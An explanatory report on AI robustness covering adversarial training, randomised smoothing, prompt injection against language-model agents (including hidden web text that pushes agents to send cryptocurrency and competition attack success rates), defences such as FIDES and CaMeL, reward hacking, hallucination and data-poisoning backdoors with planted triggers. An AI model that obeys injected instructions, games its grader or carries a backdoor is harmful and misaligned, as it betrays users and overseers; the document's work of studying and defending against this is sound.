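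This account explains transfer well, since two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns. But it doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed examples that did not use such patterns, did not transfer and could not be used to train a useful model. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

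The relabelling experiment is still strong evidence that fragile patterns cause many adversarial examples, because it is hard to see how else a model could learn about cats from mislabelled pictures of dogs. The cause matters because retraining a model on the same data may remove a blind spot in its weights, but the new model will probably learn the same fragile patterns again.

A model that ignores fragile patterns loses useful information, which helps explain the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that worried TC260 in 2019. The trade-off may not be inevitable, though. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple case in which a model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training does not produce that model.

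### Adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on fragile patterns by training it on attacked inputs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimised the average loss after the worst allowed change to each example:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

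The inner part, max, represents an attacker who looks for the change δᵢ that raises the loss most, and the outer part, min, represents the developer, who looks for parameters θ that keep this worst loss low.

The computer takes a small batch of training images and makes a random change to each one within the allowed size. It then uses the gradient to adjust these changes in several small steps that raise the loss, trimming any change that exceeds the limit after each step. Next, it adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. It repeats the process with the next batch, using the updated model to compute the new changes.

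The toy model shows why this helps. Its 1,000 small weights let the attacker move the score by 1.0, so the worst-case loss for the stop sign is high. Suppose another model reaches the same score of 0.6 using only 20 features, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Changes of 0.02 could move its score by only 0.2, so the answer would not change. Adversarial training favours the second model. But the other 980 features may have contained some useful information, and without them the model may make more mistakes on ordinary images.

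Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 in each pixel value. It classified 87.3 percent of ordinary test images correctly and 45.8 percent under their strongest attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2 percent on ordinary images after normal training, about eight percentage points higher. Robust models also had to be larger. Small networks that could learn an ordinary task sometimes gave every image the same label when they were also trained to resist a strong attack.

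The attack in this training took seven steps, each needing about as much computation as a normal update, so training took roughly eight times as much computation. A one-step attack would need much less, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with large one-step changes resisted only those changes, not the multi-step attack.

Researchers are still trying to make the faster training method reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines a fast method that failed in about half of its training runs, when the model suddenly lost its resistance to stronger attacks. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a fairly small network reached 50.45 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better used several steps and needed several times as much computation.

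### Randomised smoothing

Even strong test results after adversarial training show only that the tested attacks failed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on every copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise on each input value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). Developers usually train the model on noisy images first, so that it can classify them accurately.

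Let p_A be the probability that the model gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the final answer stays the same for every alteration with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A probability of 0.9 becomes about 1.28, and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, a change of that length could alter 1,000 values by about 0.02 each, which is about 5 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

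The proof works because a small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If a model gives one answer on 90 percent of the old cloud, it must give the same answer on more than half of the new one. This holds for any model, however large or opaque. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Smoothing would not stop the attack on the toy model, even though the attack's ℓ2 length of about 0.63 is just inside the radius in this example. With σ at 0.5, only about 78 percent of noisy copies of the stop sign would get a positive score, so the toy model's radius would be 0.38. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing never changes the answers of a linear model with two classes. To get a larger radius, a developer needs a model that classifies noisy images more reliably.

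The guarantee takes a lot of computing. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1 percent chance of an invalid guarantee. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A prediction without a guarantee used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten these times, but even a prediction without a guarantee would still need 100 runs of the model, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

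More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius but obscures more of the image. With σ at 0.25, the ImageNet model classified 67 percent of images correctly, and 49 percent were both correct and guaranteed against changes up to length 0.5. With σ at 1.0, it classified only 44 percent correctly, and 12 percent were both correct and guaranteed against changes up to length 3.0.

Those lengths are tiny compared with the changes made by many physical attacks. If a sticker covers a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel image and changes the values there by half the brightness range, the change has a length of about 61. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the original answer was right, only that small changes will not alter it. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data or model theft. An attacker may also be able to make the votes so close that the system often declines to answer, which would be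 a problem when a car must either stop or keep going.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended image models under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It scores each model by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of these models with undefended ones in July 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the best scores had not changed in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

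| Image collection | Largest change allowed | Best robust accuracy | Same model, ordinary images | Best undefended model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best score under the 8/255 limit has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' first result, but AutoAttack can still fool the leading model on about one in five of the images that the model normally classifies correctly.

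The last column of the table overstates how much defences reduce ordinary accuracy, because the best undefended models often have different designs and may have had more training data. Bunzel therefore also compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, under the ℓ2 limit, to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures are approximate, because exact matches were available for only about half the models. They are still useful to a buyer, because papers on defences usually leave out this loss, and a model with 84 percent accuracy might have lost either two points or ten to its defence.

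These scores depend on which changes the test allows. They don't predict how a model would perform against stickers, masks or fog. There is no comparable leaderboard for banks' credit or fraud models. To create one, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a small change to an application.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The same model can look strong or weak depending on what the tester knows and how hard the tester tries. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model in several ways:

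| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Several steps, prepared on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| Several steps, prepared on a separate copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| One step, with access to the model itself | 56.1% |
| Seven steps, with access to the model itself | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps, with access to the model itself | 45.8% |

A vendor that tested its model with only the first of these attacks could report that attacks had almost no effect. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained a similar copy of the model would do much better, without seeing the vendor's parameters. The allowed change to the input was the same size for every attack.

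Some defences fail completely once an attacker knows about them. For example, a developer might round every pixel value before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a standard attack can't use it to work out how to change the image. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can create them on a similar model without it, then use them against the original model.

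Attackers also have an advantage in timing. A carmaker must choose a defence before it sells the car, and an attacker can then buy one and study it for years. Employees can also leak the details. A fair test therefore gives testers the model's parameters and a full description of the defence, and lets them design an attack specifically against it. Black-box tests like those of Wang and colleagues remain useful for estimating what outsiders can do today, but a manufacturer that relies on them alone is assuming that the details of its model and defence will stay secret for as long as the car is in use.

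## Is prompt injection an adversarial input or a system flaw?

Prompt injection is both an adversarial input and a system flaw. It is an adversarial input because someone writes the injected text to make a language model give a wrong output. It is also a system flaw because the worst harm occurs when the system around the model lets that output send a message, run a program or move money, and the designers decide whether to allow that. The classification matters because it affects whether developers train the model to resist hostile text or limit what the system can do after reading it.

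### One stream of text

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a sequence. When a bank's model summarises a letter supporting a loan application, the bank's instructions, the loan officer's request and the letter all go into the same sequence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software labels each part by its role, but then joins everything into a single string.

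Developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than text in a document. This is only a learned tendency, like a vision model's tendency to recognise stop signs. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which states that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.

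An attacker types a direct injection into the system but plants an indirect one in material that the model will read later, so the user may never see it. An injection can do more harm when the model can call tools, and David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without any action by the user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

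### The case for an adversarial input

Prompt injections behave much like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers; for instance, they transfer between models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected successful injections in a public competition and reran 2,679 of them on 15 models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44 to 81 percent of the time, but those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

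Resistance to prompt injection also seems to depend on training. Dziemian and colleagues found that model family predicted resistance better than general capability did. The reused attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Such a large difference between models suggests that prompt injection is not purely a matter of system design.

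An attacker can write a prompt injection of any kind that fits in the email or web page, rather than making only a small change to an ordinary input. Guarantees such as those from randomised smoothing therefore offer little help, because they only cover changes up to a certain size.

The right response to a piece of text also depends on who wrote it, whereas a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, whoever put them there. A request to forward a report is legitimate if it comes from the user and an attack if it comes from a stranger's email, even if the words are identical. A model therefore needs reliable information about where each piece of text came from, and only the surrounding system can supply it.

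### The case for a system flaw

SQL injection is an older attack on databases. A website might insert whatever a customer types in the "surname" box into a database command. If an attacker types part of a command instead of a surname, the database may carry it out. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave a slot for the surname. The database treats anything in that slot as data.

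David C accepts the resemblance between prompt injection and SQL injection described in NIST's taxonomy, but considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A database handles commands and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, and it has to interpret the words in a letter to summarise them.

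David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. The bank's agent can make payments and a loan applicant can't, so the applicant may try to make one through the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also attributes the problem to the architecture, which deliberately combines instructions and data in one context.

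Most replies to the NCSC post accepted its diagnosis. The security company Malwarebytes agreed that language models have no firm line between instructions and data, but noted that SQL injection still occurs 27 years after its first documented use. Even a complete fix works only where developers apply it. David C has the same worry, because many websites adopted SQL databases before they adopted the protection, and a decade of breaches followed.

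Drawing on an essay from Lawfare and Bruce Schneier's blog, the consultancy Steelwise describes prompt injection as the first stage of a longer attack and objects to treating the whole attack as a single vulnerability. After the injection, the intruder gains privileges, stays in the system and takes harmful actions. Defenders can therefore assume that some injections will succeed and try to block the later stages. This is a good argument for the system view, because a bank can control its agent's access to payments much more reliably than it can control every sentence the agent reads.

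### Training, filters and limits

*AgentSys* (2026) sorts defences against indirect prompt injection into three layers: training and prompting that make the model more robust, filters that detect or clean hostile text, and controls on the system. Developers who see prompt injection as an adversarial input will concentrate on the model and its filters, while those who see it as a system flaw will put more effort into the controls.

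Meta trains its SecAlign models on many examples in which the correct response follows the user's request and ignores any instructions in the accompanying data. Yet Dziemian and colleagues found that open-weight models, a group that included SecAlign-70B, were generally easier to hijack than the leading closed ones. OpenAI's approach is closer to the adversarial training that researchers use for image models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its models, so that the company could fix them before wider release.

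Filters that block known hostile phrases are a weaker defence, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. David C recommends clearly marking outside text as data, which makes attacks harder, and distrusting any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

The NCSC post recommends designing the system so that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. After reading an applicant's letter, the bank's agent could do only what the applicant is allowed to do, so it could not make a payment. This protects the bank however persuasive the letter is. But it rules out much of what companies want agents for, and The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

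A company can combine these approaches. OpenAI trains its models to resist injections. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI also advised developers in its March 2026 guidance to design systems that limit the damage from a successful manipulation.

### How often attackers succeed

Two large public competitions give the broadest measurements. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4 percent, succeeded. The attempts included direct and indirect attacks, and the indirect ones succeeded more often.

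Dziemian and colleagues tested only indirect injection, working with AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which still failed in 13 of its 37 scored scenarios.

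In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it, so the rates understate how often attackers gained control. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

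A success rate of 0.5 percent can still be serious. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works at that rate, it will hijack about 50 of them. Participants in the competition needed about 31 attempts for each success, so a company that logs failed tool calls, as David C recommends, might notice an attacker practising. It would have no log of those attempts if the attacker practised on another model and relied on the attack transferring.

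AI companies also publish their own measurements. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, and The Decoder reports figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol come from Cross.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
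| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
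| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | Not stated | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | Not stated | 2.87% |

Attack success rates against Opus 4.6 range from 0 to 78.6 percent, so a single figure for a model means little without the setting and the number of attempts. Repeated attempts were also far from independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86 percent of the time, and 200 would almost never all fail. Since 200 attempts reached only 78.6 percent, some cases must have been much harder to attack than others. A company could use results like these to decide which tasks it can safely give an agent.

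Opus 5 is the strongest evidence that training and safeguards can work. The Decoder suggests that it may have solved the problem for browser agents. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet seen on Gray Swan's test, and Opus 5 did better a month later. But even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. Attackers also choose their methods after studying the defence, so the next attack may not resemble those in the sample. A low measured rate does not refute David C's claim that nobody may ever fully eliminate prompt injection, because that claim is about guarantees.

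OpenAI's results show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks as the 2025 competition. GPT-6 Sol failed hundreds of times as often on indirect injections as on direct ones, although the two tests may have differed in difficulty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier model. One likely reason is that an agent needs outside material to do its job, so it cannot disregard it.

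### Separating commands from data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, an agent that keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to a calendar. An ordinary agent puts the emails into the same sequence as the user's request. FIDES stores them in memory, and its planning model sees only a name for each stored item.

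A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails and reports whether they contain a meeting request. Developers can restrict its answer to yes or no so that the answer cannot carry a hidden instruction, but Costa and colleagues tested a version without this restriction. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date and names and stores them as another item. The planning model passes that item to the calendar without reading it.

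FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything it derives from untrusted data is untrusted too. Before an important action, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. The policy might forbid a bank transfer once the planning model has read untrusted text. The code applies the same rule whatever an email contains, so an attacker can't get round it by finding better wording.

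Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated environments. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, attackers hijacked an undefended agent 152 times. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three hijackings of FIDES with its policy checks, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that none was real. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

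| Environment | No defence | Policy checks alone | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of about 50 percent of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84 percent for the undefended agent and 42 percent for an agent with policy checks alone. Some of the drop from the undefended agent's rate came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling the stored items. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, and today's models would probably do better.

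FIDES blocks some tasks on purpose, so a better model would not recover all the lost tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. The policy does not distinguish these instructions from an injection. A bank could ask an employee to approve such payments, but the agent would then save less time than intended.

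FIDES also leaves the second model open to manipulation. A hostile email could make it produce an empty summary, and a loan letter could make it describe a risky applicant as a safe one. The attacker could no longer use the letter to move money, but a loan officer who trusted the summary might make a bad loan.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses a similar separation. Its planning model writes a complete plan from the user's request before the system reads any outside data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's policies limit which tools the agent can use and where data can go, so they can block some unsafe actions even if an attacker has corrupted the plan.

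This approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planning model writes a plan in advance, with many branches for events such as a cookie notice or a failed click. A separate vision model then identifies what is on the screen, and the system follows the matching branch. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

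An attacker cannot add a new step to such a plan, but can still mislead the vision model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues used fake cookie notices and slightly altered pixels in advertisements to send the agent down a branch the attacker preferred. The altered advertisements were adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, and separating commands from data did not stop them.

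## What counts as a model flaw?

Model flaws are weaknesses in a trained model. The EU's AI Act uses the term without defining it. Most flaws arise from ordinary training, because the developer chose the wrong objective, the data contained a misleading pattern, conditions changed after training or the model learned to guess. Attackers plant others by corrupting the training data. TC260's 2024 framework puts model theft in the same entry as tampering, but theft is not a model flaw in this sense because it does not change how the model works.

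### Wrongly specified objectives

Training makes a model good at whatever its loss function measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. Suppose a bank earns 1,000 euros on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 10,000 on each default. Its developers train a model to make as few wrong predictions as possible. An applicant with a 20 percent chance of defaulting will probably repay, so the model predicts repayment and the bank lends. On average the bank loses 1,200 euros on each such loan:

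0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = −1,200.

The bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above about 9 percent. More data or a larger network would not help, because the model already does well at the task its developers set. If the model outputs a probability for each applicant, the bank can correct the mistake by moving the cut-off, without changing the model. If it outputs only "repay" or "default", the developers have to put the real costs into the loss function and retrain it.

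The objective is harder to write down for a language model. Developers often have a grader, a person or another model, score the model's answers, and then train the model to produce answers that score well. Where the highest-scoring answers differ from what users want, the model learns to produce the high-scoring ones, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, not a measurement. Measuring the problem is difficult because a tester needs a better description of what users want than the developer had.

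### Accidental patterns

A model can also learn a pattern that just happens to hold in its training data. Imagine that nearly all the loans from one branch of the bank were repaid because an unusually careful loan officer worked there. The model learns that the branch's code predicts repayment. After the officer retires, the model approves the branch's applicants too readily.

Training cannot distinguish this pattern from a sound one, since relying on either lowers the loss. An ordinary test won't reveal it if the test records come from the same years, because the pattern holds there too. The bank could instead change only the branch code on a sample of applications and see whether the scores move, but somebody would first have to suspect the branch code. The fragile image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are a different problem, because they still predict the right label in new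 photographs until an attacker alters them.

Language models learn shortcuts from familiar text. If a riddle appears on thousands of web pages with the same answer, its wording becomes a good predictor of that answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested what happens when a key detail changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) attributes about 8 percent of the wrong answers in their tests to models that solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

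### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues built their test to measure how often models fail at things that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, without giving them search or other tools.

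They then compared two scores. The usual score is the share of tries that are correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. The family's strict score is the product of these chances for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 tries still gets 96 percent on the usual score, but its strict score for the family falls to 5/15, or 33 percent.

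| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged about 97 percent on single tries and 85.8 percent on the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to a question to be right. If their errors had been independent, the strict score would have been only about 61 percent. It was higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

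For a bank, the stricter score is often the relevant one. An agent that copies 16 figures from a scanned loan application has to get all of them right, and a clerk who has watched it succeed ten times will probably stop checking. Kelly and colleagues classed 73 percent of the wrong answers as errors in reading an image. Extra reasoning hardly helped with vision tasks. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision.

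These figures overstate how often models fail on everyday easy questions, because the test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores. The volunteers did not answer 16 related questions in a row, so the test doesn't establish whether people are more consistent than the models.

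### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Training minimises the average loss on the training data, so it does not guarantee a low loss on the data the model processes in use.

The mix of inputs may change. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 4 percent of salaried applicants and 20 percent of self-employed ones. When nine in ten applicants are salaried, its overall error rate is 5.6 percent. The bank then launches a phone app that attracts many self-employed people, and the two groups become equal in size. The error rate rises to 12 percent, although no parameter has changed. New equipment can have a similar effect. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes the format or presentation of the images.

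In other cases the inputs look the same but their relationship to the outcome changes. In a recession, applicants with the same incomes and debts as before may default twice as often. A monitor that compares new applications with old ones would find nothing unusual, and the bank would learn of the problem only when borrowers stopped paying, perhaps a year later. A model can also cause the shift through a feedback loop. Nolte and colleagues mention film recommendations that change viewers' tastes.

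In a recent case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets, though the order covered only California. The ban will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

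A closed lane with cones and temporary signs differs from the roads these cars usually drive on, so the behaviour is consistent with distribution shift. But an outdated map or a badly chosen driving rule could produce the same behaviour, and those are faults in the system around the model.

Average safety figures can hide this kind of weakness. Only a small share of driving involves construction closures, so a car could handle most of them badly without much effect on its overall crash rate.

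### Confident false output

Language models hallucinate because they predict likely text whether or not their training data establishes the answer. If a user asks when an obscure painter was born, a model can give a plausible but wrong year as fluently as the correct one.

Scoring rules can make hallucination worse. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that grading correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question, and companies to train them to do so. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing a painter's birth year. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns none, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess loses 0.8 points on average, so declining scores better. Hallucination therefore results partly from wrongly specified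 objectives.

Artificial Analysis designed its AA-Omniscience test with such a penalty. The test began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and all but three of the models tried were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The current version is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

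This formula leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines the other 150 has a hallucination rate of 50 percent, although only 15 percent of its responses are wrong. In the table below, the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November 2026. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models are the lowest rates that Artificial Analysis lists for the current version of the test. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

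| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort settings differ, but the spread is wide enough to suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, the rate for OpenAI's leading model fell from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

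A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, though. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate listed, at 8 percent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21 percent it failed to get right. If nobody checks the answers, a bank should care most about that 12 percent. The hallucination rate is more useful for deciding how far to trust a model on subjects it knows little about.

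### How a backdoor gets into a model

Data poisoning uses the ordinary training process to plant a flaw. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, t, with a chosen output, y*. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σ L(f(xⱼ + t; θ), y*).

The first sum runs over the honest examples and the second over the poisoned ones. Honest examples almost never contain the trigger, so a model with enough parameters can fit both sets. Suppose a dishonest bank employee adds 50 invented loans to the records, all marked as repaid and all with the odd phrase "garden studio seven" in the loan-purpose field. The model learns to treat that phrase as a sign of an excellent borrower, while its decisions about everyone else barely change.

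Crude poisoning works less well. If the employee had simply marked some ordinary defaults as repaid, those false records would have conflicted with thousands of accurate records of similar borrowers.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. This requirement would protect large language models, because they train on so much text. The 13-billion-parameter model in a 2025 experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1 percent of that, a share used in earlier research, would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment.

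*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in that text. With some extra variations in the amount of clean text and three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

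The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in which the model should produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training. They ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, which measures how unpredictable each token is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

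Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. With 250, it worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, even though the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 percent of the smallest's. One likely reason is that clean text contains nothing about the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples.

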